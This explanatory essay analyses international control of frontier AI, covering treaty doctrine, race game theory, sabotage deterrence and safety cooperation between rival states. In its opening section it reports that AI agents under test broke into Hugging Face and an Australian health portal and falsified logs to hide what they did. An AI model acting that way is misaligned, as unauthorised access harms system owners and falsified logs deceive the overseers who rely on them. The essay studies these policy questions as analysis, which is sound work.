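# Whether governments can jointly control advanced AI while building their own

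## The question: shared control, national programmes

Many governments now ask for joint control of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of them also pay to build such systems at home. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, was among the first leaders to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland published the Call on 21 September 2026, after launching it with the Prime Minister of Norway. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, von der Leyen had announced InvestAI, a European Union plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very large models. The Foreign Minister of the United Arab Emirates also signed the Call, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon family of models. The Call does not address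 such national programmes.

Leaders who call for shared control of advanced AI while building their own may be hypocritical, or they may be doing nothing odder than a government that builds roads and sets speed limits. The comparison is imperfect because no government fears that a neighbour with faster roads will come to dominate it. Which reading is closer to the truth depends on what these leaders mean by control and how much freedom of action they would have to give up.

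The signatories are acting now because of a run of incidents in 2026. They describe AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" but name no cases. Two incidents fit that description. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing their hacking skills. VOA, the US international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. VOA adds that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian case may matter more to diplomats because an American company's system accessed another state's records. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian Prime Minister,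 also pointed to warnings from AI companies' representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

### Control, and what it leaves alone

In diplomatic texts, control of AI means that humans direct and oversee AI systems and can stop them. The signatories of the Call want independent tests before release, shared reports of serious incidents and, perhaps, a new international institution. The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in February of making human control "a technical reality -- not a slogan". He welcomed the Call in September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), on the same day that a UN scientific panel published a brief on the risk that humans lose control of AI.

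None of this is a request to build less, though other groups do ask for that. More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and other public figures signed the Rome Declaration of July 2026, which, Common Dreams reports, called for both a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development and the elimination of nuclear weapons. In a slowdown, everyone continues development at a lower pace. A cap lets developers build freely up to a fixed size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) discusses an international organisation that would oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computing. A ban goes further. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

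A government can want AI that is both more capable and better controlled. It can pay for a stronger model and for the tests, monitoring and shutdown procedures needed to control it. In practice, greater capability makes control harder. The agents that entered Hugging Face were a problem because they were good at breaking in, and any gain in that skill raises the standard their overseers have to meet. If oversight permanently fell behind, the demand for control would become a demand to slow or stop, because a state cannot insist on human direction while running a system that nobody can direct. The Call does not say what its signatories would do at that point, beyond suggesting that states convene when models cross certain capability thresholds.

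The word "control" also leaves open who would hold it. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that politicians are losing control of the companies and mistake this for losing control of a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would rather enforce existing European rules and computer-crime laws, with prison terms or fines in the billions, than spend years on a global accord. His concern about time is reasonable. But European and American prosecutors have little power over a developer in China and none over a foreign government's own laboratory, which an agreement between states would have to cover. The United States resisted a global approach from the opposite direction. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February 2026,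 The Star reported. Seven months later, Washington agreed with Beijing to hold talks on AI risk and set up a channel for warnings about incidents.

### Common concern and common heritage

International lawyers call a matter a "common concern of humankind" when its effects reach all states but the activity behind it stays national. The parties to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* of 1992 used this phrase in its preamble to describe changes in the climate. According to Common Home of Humanity, an advocacy group that regrets the outcome, Malta had proposed in September 1988 to recognise the stable climate as the common *heritage* of humankind, but "common concern" had replaced that wording by December.

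In the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, states declared the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim any part of the seabed, and the rights to its minerals belong to humanity as a whole. The doctrine has been controversial since the 1960s. *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, from The Wealth of the Commons, notes that some commentators think it out of fashion because nobody has applied it in seabed mining and later environmental treaties did not adopt it. But the negotiators of the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas preferred it to common concern.

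If AI were common heritage, a national gigafactory would resemble a state's claim to part of the seabed. The principle of common concern covers harmful effects and does not change ownership. The preamble of the climate convention affirms states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources and their responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of others. A party to the convention may own coal mines and power stations. By the same reasoning, a state could own data centres and models but would be responsible for their effects abroad. National programmes would therefore be lawful under such a principle, though not necessarily harmless, and states could still agree on limits later.

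The duties that the principle places on states are less certain. *Sovereignty Strikes Back* (Ahmad and Bogdanova, 2025) sets out three, drawn from a doctrine that the Swiss trade lawyer Thomas Cottier developed. States should cooperate in good faith. They should do their "homework" by taking adequate measures within their own borders; for AI, that might be a law requiring companies to test models and report incidents. They should also act against free riders, if necessary through trade measures or sanctions that are proportionate, transparent and open to judicial review. Only the duty to cooperate has wide support among scholars, and the other two are proposals for what the law should become. When the paper was written, no legal instrument had formally tied even the duty to cooperate to common concern.

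Since then the duty to cooperate has gained legal support. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, restated that climate change is a common concern of humankind and affirmed that states have a customary obligation to cooperate on it. Customary law comes from general practice that states accept as law, and it binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. On sea level rise, the judges wrote that cooperation is "not a matter of choice for States but a legal obligation". They based this duty on the UN Charter and the interdependence of states, so the phrase "common concern" did not create it by itself. An advisory opinion carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case.

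In *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, Cottier (2021), the doctrine's own author, reviews the treaties on climate, biodiversity and plant genetic resources and finds "very limited success". He attributes this to a lack of reciprocity. A state that cuts emissions bears the burden, every state benefits, and none has to do the same in return. Trade agreements and nuclear disarmament did better for a long time without any appeal to common concern, because each side got something for what it gave. AI could resemble either group. A government that restrains its developers alone may hand an advantage to a rival, which is similar to the problem in climate policy. But a runaway agent can do damage at home first, and Hugging Face is itself an American company. To the extent that states fear their own systems, they have selfish reasons to control them and need less solidarity from others.

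Official texts on AI do not appear to use the phrase, and no legal scholar seems to have worked the idea out for AI, though this is hard to prove. Cottier comes close when he lists cyberspace, information technology and big data among the areas "yet untapped". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a state duty to regulate AI on other grounds, namely the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* uses the economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a treaty, expresses the same idea without the phrase, arguing that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from cross-border risks unless they cooperate.

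Calling AI a common concern is therefore an argument by analogy. Cottier's test, as Ahmad and Bogdanova summarise it, requires a real cross-border problem that states can solve only together, and a likelihood of harm to global peace, stability and welfare. The breach of the Australian portal shows that the problem can cross borders. Experts dispute whether AI threatens peace and stability, and the duty that the Court found for the climate will not extend to AI without practice and agreement among states. States may hesitate, as they have before. When the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, most of the states that commented, including Finland on behalf of the Nordic countries, at first supported replacing "common concern" with the vaguer "pressing concern". Finland later asked for the original wording, and the Commission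 restored it in 2021.

### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Training one takes a vast amount of compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A treaty cap on compute would limit the number of these operations or the chips that perform them.

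Companies build most of these models. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A "national programme" is therefore usually a package of public money, electricity, land, chips and trade rules built around private firms, and rarely a government laboratory. A government that promises other governments it will control AI has to impose those controls on its own firms.

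Advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The order was the same in autumn 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, says that the United States holds an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either country on its own, though such states may keep some technological independence if they act together. France has the company Mistral AI, the Emirates have Falcon, and the European Union plans to build gigafactories.

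Neither the United States nor China was among the Call's first signatories, so most of the control the signatories want would fall on other countries' companies. The signatories' own programmes are attempts to catch up, so the form of an agreement matters to them. A cap at the size of today's largest training runs would leave European developers plenty of room to grow, while a halt to all further development would keep them behind.

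### Four depths of cooperation

States that build AI can cooperate by exchanging information, adopting common standards, accepting verified limits, or developing systems together. Each of these requires a government to give up more than the one before, but states need not take them in order. For example, rivals may agree on a limit without having agreed on how to test a model.

Exchanging information about AI failures leaves everyone free to train larger models, but it requires governments to give up some secrecy. A government has to admit that a system in its territory went wrong, and a rival may learn from the admission what the system could do. The government also has to know about the failure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, expects that the American and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies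 to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

Under common standards, a government can no longer set easier rules than its rivals, and its companies lose some speed. Noema describes what such standards might include: regular tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by outsiders with access to staff and records, and, for models past a warning threshold, independent experts' approval of the developer's "safety case", the reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. Kratsios's complaint about "bureaucracies and centralised control" applies to such standards. A more practical worry is that each state polices its own companies, and a state that does so strictly cannot tell whether the others do.

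Verified limits are meant to address that worry, but they demand more of governments. A government must limit what its developers may do, even when exceeding the limit would be to its advantage, and let outsiders check compliance. Inspectors who count chips or examine training runs may also learn things of commercial or military value. Anews reports that Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. The comparison suits a government with its own AI programme, since many states run nuclear power stations under IAEA inspection.

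A state that develops AI jointly gives up sole possession of the result, and with it the lead that a national programme is meant to win. There are working examples of joint development in science. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building the experimental fusion reactor ITER together. The founders of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote into its convention that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that it would make its results public. AXR Lab's *the dark forest of ai cooperation* argues that CERN was possible largely because its research offered no country an immediate advantage. Frontier AI offers many such advantages, so joint development between rivals is the least likely of the four. It is easier to imagine among allies. Von der Leyen likened the gigafactories to a CERN for AI when she announced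 them, but the partners in that scheme are European, and they are pooling their resources to compete with everyone else.

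## How competition changes the incentive to cooperate

A government may want every country to slow down and still refuse to go first. Its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do and how much it would lose by guessing wrong. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that look alike to an outside observer.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whether the other confesses or keeps silent. So both confess, and they spend longer in prison than if both had kept silent. Promising beforehand to keep silent doesn't change this, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

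In the stag hunt, an example that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts his partner keeps hunting the stag. If he suspects his partner will go after a hare, he does better to do the same.

States in a prisoner's dilemma need an agreement that changes the payoffs, for example through penalties, whereas states in a stag hunt may need only good reason to believe that the others will cooperate.

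### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI development or to race. The payoffs here are illustrative. If both restrain, each receives 6. If only one races, it receives 10 and the other receives 2. If both race, each receives 5. Racing also risks a catastrophe, which would leave both states with −100. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do, so a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p.

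| What a state can expect | No risk | p = 2%, q = 3% | p = 5%, q = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| It restrains while its rival races | 2 | −0.04 | −3.1 |
| Both race | 5 | 1.85 | −1.3 |

At risks of 2% and 3%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If its rival holds back, it gets 7.8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1.85 by racing and −0.04 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 1.85 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

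At 5% and 6% the game becomes a stag hunt. A state now prefers to restrain if its rival does, since racing alone would yield only 4.5. But if the rival races, the state still does better by racing too (−1.3) than by restraining (−3.1). It therefore races if it thinks its rival is less than about 55% likely to restrain, even though it would prefer that neither raced.

Once p passes about 3.6%, a state no longer has an incentive to race alone. It may still race for fear of being left behind if its rival is racing, because it already bears the rival's risk and weighs only the risk its own entry would add. With p at 5%, restraint is the better reply to a racing rival only if q exceeds about 7.7%.

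Governments may also disagree about the size of the risks. Suppose one puts them at 5% and 6% and the other at 2% and 3%. The less worried government races regardless, and if the more worried one knows this, it races too. Evidence that raised the less worried government's estimates could change the outcome even if neither government trusted the other more.

### When the game repeats

States that develop AI side by side for years make this choice again and again, and a state that cheats today can expect its rival to respond tomorrow. Call the payoff from racing alone T (temptation), from mutual restraint R (reward) and from mutual racing P (punishment). Suppose that each state restrains until the other races and then races for ever. A state that keeps restraining gets R in every round, while one that cheats gets T once and P from then on. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives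 to the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if the state is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Restraint pays if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With risks of 2% and 3%, the threshold is (7.8 − 6) / (7.8 − 1.85), or about 0.30. A state that values the next round a third as much as the present one would therefore have reason to cooperate. The calculation assumes that both sides survive a catastrophe and play again, which is optimistic. It also shows only that cooperation is possible, because two states that expect each other to race forever have no reason to stop.

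A rival also can't respond to cheating it hasn't noticed. If cheating stays hidden for five rounds, the threshold rises from 0.30 to about 0.79, so cooperation depends heavily on methods of checking compliance.

All of this assumes that a state which falls behind in one round can answer in the next. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that chance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses Nick Bostrom's definition of such an advantage as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. In the example, suppose one unanswered round of racing gives the racer some chance of such a lead, and the lead is worth 10 in every later round. At a 20% chance, the discount factor required for cooperation rises to about 0.42. Above about 51%, no discount factor is high enough. Patience then no longer helps, because a more patient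 state also places more value on future dominance.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Real developers choose how cautious to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

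A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. At e = 0 a team does not mind losing, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then calculates the Nash equilibrium for teams with different amounts of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its choice alone. With μ set at 1.5, the paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

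| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Greater enmity raises the danger, and here extra teams do too. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because each then settles on a moderate level of caution. A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on its margin over the runner-up, and in a close race it takes almost no precautions. As the middle row shows, when enmity is low, making all capabilities public is sometimes safer than having each team know only its own.

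The political scientist Sarah Kreps comes close to the opposite view in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the problem because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps worries about wars that start through miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about accidents caused by haste, so more information could reduce one danger and increase the other.

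The teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams might move away from the equilibrium by coordinating, but that secrecy can damage the trust this requires. Their result is therefore a reason not to publicise who is ahead in an unrestrained race. It is a much weaker reason to withhold information that rivals use to check compliance with a limit, or reports of failures that reveal little about capability.

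### The case for racing

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term for AI that can pursue complex goals on its own and at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They set out the premises of the argument for racing to build AGI and conclude that racing is against even the likely winner's interests.

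Supporters of racing argue that if AGI is feasible soon, its benefits, such as cures for diseases, should not wait, and that safety researchers need advanced systems both to study and to use as assistants. But if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, and legislatures and diplomats cannot work twice as fast to keep up. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

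A second premise is that the first state to control AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, because automating labour and research would give it economic and technological superiority, which would become military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would be large enough. If progress is gradual, a state whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also narrow the gap by imitating or stealing models. If AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly, the leader's advantage might grow, but the leader would also be more likely to lose control of the systems, and then no state would hold the advantage.

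Other sceptics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection with Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions and the defender has many ways to adapt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and to vary across fields, so no single moment would let one side impose its will. An analysis from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that countries that lose the sprint could pull ahead later if they withstand AI-caused disruption better. An essay in Lawfare objects to the race metaphor itself because competition in AI has no finish line.

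Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, counter that today's small gaps are poor evidence of future ones, because a state that fully automated AI research might turn a lead of months into one that rivals could not close. Nobody can settle this in advance, and leaders will act on what they believe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, trace an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, and a false expectation could have the same effect.

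The next premise is that a country's security and prosperity depend on which state wins. In the United States, supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian government would use its dominance to entrench surveillance and abolish free elections, and any state would have reason to fear a dominant adversary. In a milder form of this concern, which scholars of international relations call relative gains, a state judges an outcome by its position against a rival as well as by its own benefit. It may refuse an agreement that would benefit both states because its rival would gain more or could get ahead by cheating.

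Even a little of this concern can undo a stag hunt. Suppose that a state in the worked example subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. At risks of 5% and 6%, it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone only while that fraction is below about 0.16. A state that gives its rival's gains a sixth of the weight of its own is back in a prisoner's dilemma. (The same sum counts the rival's share of a catastrophe as a partial consolation, which is a fair warning about this way of thinking.)

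Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner would suffer too. They list takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, smaller disruptions that build up to a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work that made AI systems act as their designers intend would directly address only the first danger. A rival that saw itself losing, for example, could still start a war. The reply is strongest for a state that fears these disasters more than it fears its rival, and they do not claim that every state does.

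The argument for racing also holds only if a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that this is inevitable. In 2025 they found relatively little government investment in cutting-edge AI, a continuing flow of talent between countries, and many leading models that anyone could download. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. A state that starts racing because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

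Their argument changes the payoffs in stages. They ask readers to attend to the order of the numbers and to ignore their size.

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the strategic advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

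The last row is a stag hunt. In the row above it, racing does as well as restraint if the rival shows restraint and better if the rival races, so the conclusion depends on the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper justifies this increase by the risks that deterrence and cooperation could reduce. But cooperation can reduce those risks only if states keep their agreements, and the paper says that concrete proposals for enforcement are scarce. It shows convincingly that a race could be worse for its winner than supporters of racing admit, but not that restraint is safe for a state that doubts its rival, since restraining alone is still the worst result in every row.

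### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also deter a rival from racing by threatening to disable its AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a system in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state would not bid for superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, covertly if possible and by force as a last resort. In the games above, this threat lowers the payoff from racing alone.

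The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. The resemblance is loose because nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

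Wildeford and Delaney list the proposal's assumptions in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Superintelligence must seem likely to let its first owner dominate other states. The trailing state, which they take to be China, must prefer risking war to being dominated. The leading state, which they take to be the United States, must prefer negotiating a limit on AI to fighting that war. Both must understand all this, and each must know roughly how far the other has progressed.

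The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI capability grows in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which a rival should say that the next step is too far. Developers might also conceal their work, or a rival might see it and misjudge what the system could do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could draw a usable red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. They cite projections that this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They add that deterrence can work with imprecise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but have never specified how destructive it would have to be.

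That example also points to the problem of escalation. Sabotaging a nuclear power's most valued project risks nuclear war, so a state may prefer to come second. Suppose, in the worked example, that the rival races alone at p = 2%, and that sabotage would certainly restore the value of mutual restraint, 6, unless it led to a war worth −100. Without a war, the restrained state would gain about 6 from sabotage, so carrying out the threat would be irrational if the risk of war were above roughly 6%. A state that feared permanent domination would consider losing the race much worse than the example assumes, and might accept a greater risk.

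Mazarr, a RAND analyst, considers the threat unbelievable for another reason: neither country could strike enough of the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM would make war more likely, because both sides would be permanently ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, whereas under mutual assured destruction neither could gain by striking first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive. They think deterrence might gain a few years, until better algorithms and hardware made large data centres less necessary, but they cannot tell whether it would carry more risk of nuclear escalation than a race.

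Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that rivals will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine for it, so it is better to agree on gradual escalation steps, discuss thresholds and introduce inspections. They regard deterrence as a path to cooperation, because a state that can disable a rival's project has some means of enforcing a limit. This is a serious answer to the shortage of enforcement proposals, but it requires rivals to communicate well when they trust each other least.

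MAIM's supporters also make the unusual demand that states avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see a drastic escalation. By contrast, Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while protecting and dispersing their own and continuing to invest so that neither falls far behind. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict through resilience. This approach is easier to combine with building AI at home, and it removes some of the fear that drives governments to race. But a well-protected programme is harder to stop if its owner breaks a promise, and resilience does not by itself slow AI development.

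### What companies and the White House have said

Public statements are imperfect evidence of how the players see their payoffs, but those of 2026 were unusually direct. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

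Frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for this because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This request is weaker than asking for a pause or a slowdown, and a developer that fully intended to keep racing could sign the letter and give up little.

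Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which may be the wrong label. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it knew that all the others would hold back, whereas in a stag hunt it would hold back too. The signatories describe a reluctance to go first, which fits either game equally well. Only if their rivals did slow down would it become clear which game they are in. Companies also have motives that states lack, and a leading company might welcome rules that keep its competitors from catching up.

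OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that always preferred racing would not have paused, although a short pause after a public failure gives up less than lasting restraint would. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote afterwards that no lab had solved alignment (making AI act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

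Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Each company could accept evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but left the pace of progress to be settled with others.

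CBS News and the Associated Press reported that in late September President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A government would say this if it thought the danger was small, but also if it took the danger seriously and expected China to race regardless. New evidence of danger might change its mind in the first case, but in the second it would need some assurance about China before slowing down.

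## What rivals can share without helping each other compete

Rivals that refuse to slow down can still cooperate on safety work that doesn't help either of them win. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet warhead without orders, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and examines which kinds of AI safety work carry a similarly low risk.

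### The test for sharing

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a government considering joint safety work with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, which would be a drawback for a state that wanted those gains for itself. It might benefit the rival more than the government. It might expose secrets, including some unrelated to AI. In a joint study of how AI could attack digital infrastructure, for example, each side might have to describe the weaknesses of its own infrastructure. Finally, it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

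Trust affects how a government can use what it receives from a rival. A testing method requires little trust because the recipient can try it out, but an incident report or a test score is only as reliable as the sender.

The authors drew the four risks from game-theoretic accounts of cooperation between states. They then judged qualitatively, by argument and example, how far each risk arises in four areas: research on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure such as software and computing power, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). They found infrastructure and evaluations more challenging than verification research and protocols, but do not advise against cooperating on them. They do not claim to have covered every risk or every area. They also did not compare the benefits, so a riskier area could still be the most worthwhile. They all work at European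 or North American institutions, and a Chinese team might have a different sense of what is sensitive.

### Six candidate subjects

Rivals could work together on ways to verify claims about AI, such as a state's claim that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of compute. They would exchange designs, software and the results of trials. Each would gain a tool it could trust because its own engineers had helped to build it, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured nuclear explosions together in 1988. Measuring the compute used in a training run does not improve the model, so little capability would leak. A bigger worry is that the work would expose secrets. The designers of a device for checking chips may need detailed knowledge of those chips, and an inspector in a data centre may notice how its owner guards it. The parties to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states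 fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by setting the resolution of the sensors in advance. A rival could also build a flaw into a verification tool that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Shared protocols, such as a rule for what a developer must do when a model crosses a danger threshold, carry even less risk of a leak because the two sides exchange only text, most of which records what both already know. The protocols also give each government some assurance that its own strict rules will not put its companies at a disadvantage. Governments could build on existing commitments. 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments that a state-backed think tank released in 2024, and AI companies made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul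 that year. The trouble with standards is usually political, because states and companies try to write them to suit their own products.

Testing methods are harder to share without helping a rival. The two sides would exchange procedures, scoring rules and software, so that each could interpret the other's results and find faults in its own tests. But good testing also involves elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, and these discoveries can also improve a rival's products. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A state that wanted a dangerous skill could also use a precise test of that skill to measure how close it was to getting it.

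The new channel between the United States and China is meant to carry incident reports, which would describe what a system did and how its developer stopped it. The recipient could look for the same fault in its own systems before it caused damage, and would be obliged to share similar reports in return. But a report would reveal something about the system's abilities and might describe a vulnerability the developer had not yet fixed, so governments would probably send some details late and leave others out. Bucknall and colleagues propose cooperation on a common definition of an incident and on who should learn what about it. This is safer than exchanging reports, and would at least let each country count the same things.

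Interest in incident reporting grew in the autumn of 2026. On 9 October, a new US government task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Four days later, about 400 scientists asked for an international body that would keep a registry of significant incidents and eventually make it public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

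Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals or terrorists to obtain a model that can hack hospitals or help design a pathogen. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding expect this common interest to grow because powerful models are reaching groups that have no large data centres of their own. The two governments could exchange warnings about particular groups and agree on standards for guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. They have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. But each government's spies are among the thieves the other side's developers most need to keep out. Detailed descriptions of a developer's defences would show those spies what to expect, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing only high-level standards and keeping each organisation's specific measures secret. Secure storage also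 doesn't help with models whose developers publish the weights, as DeepSeek and Meta have done.

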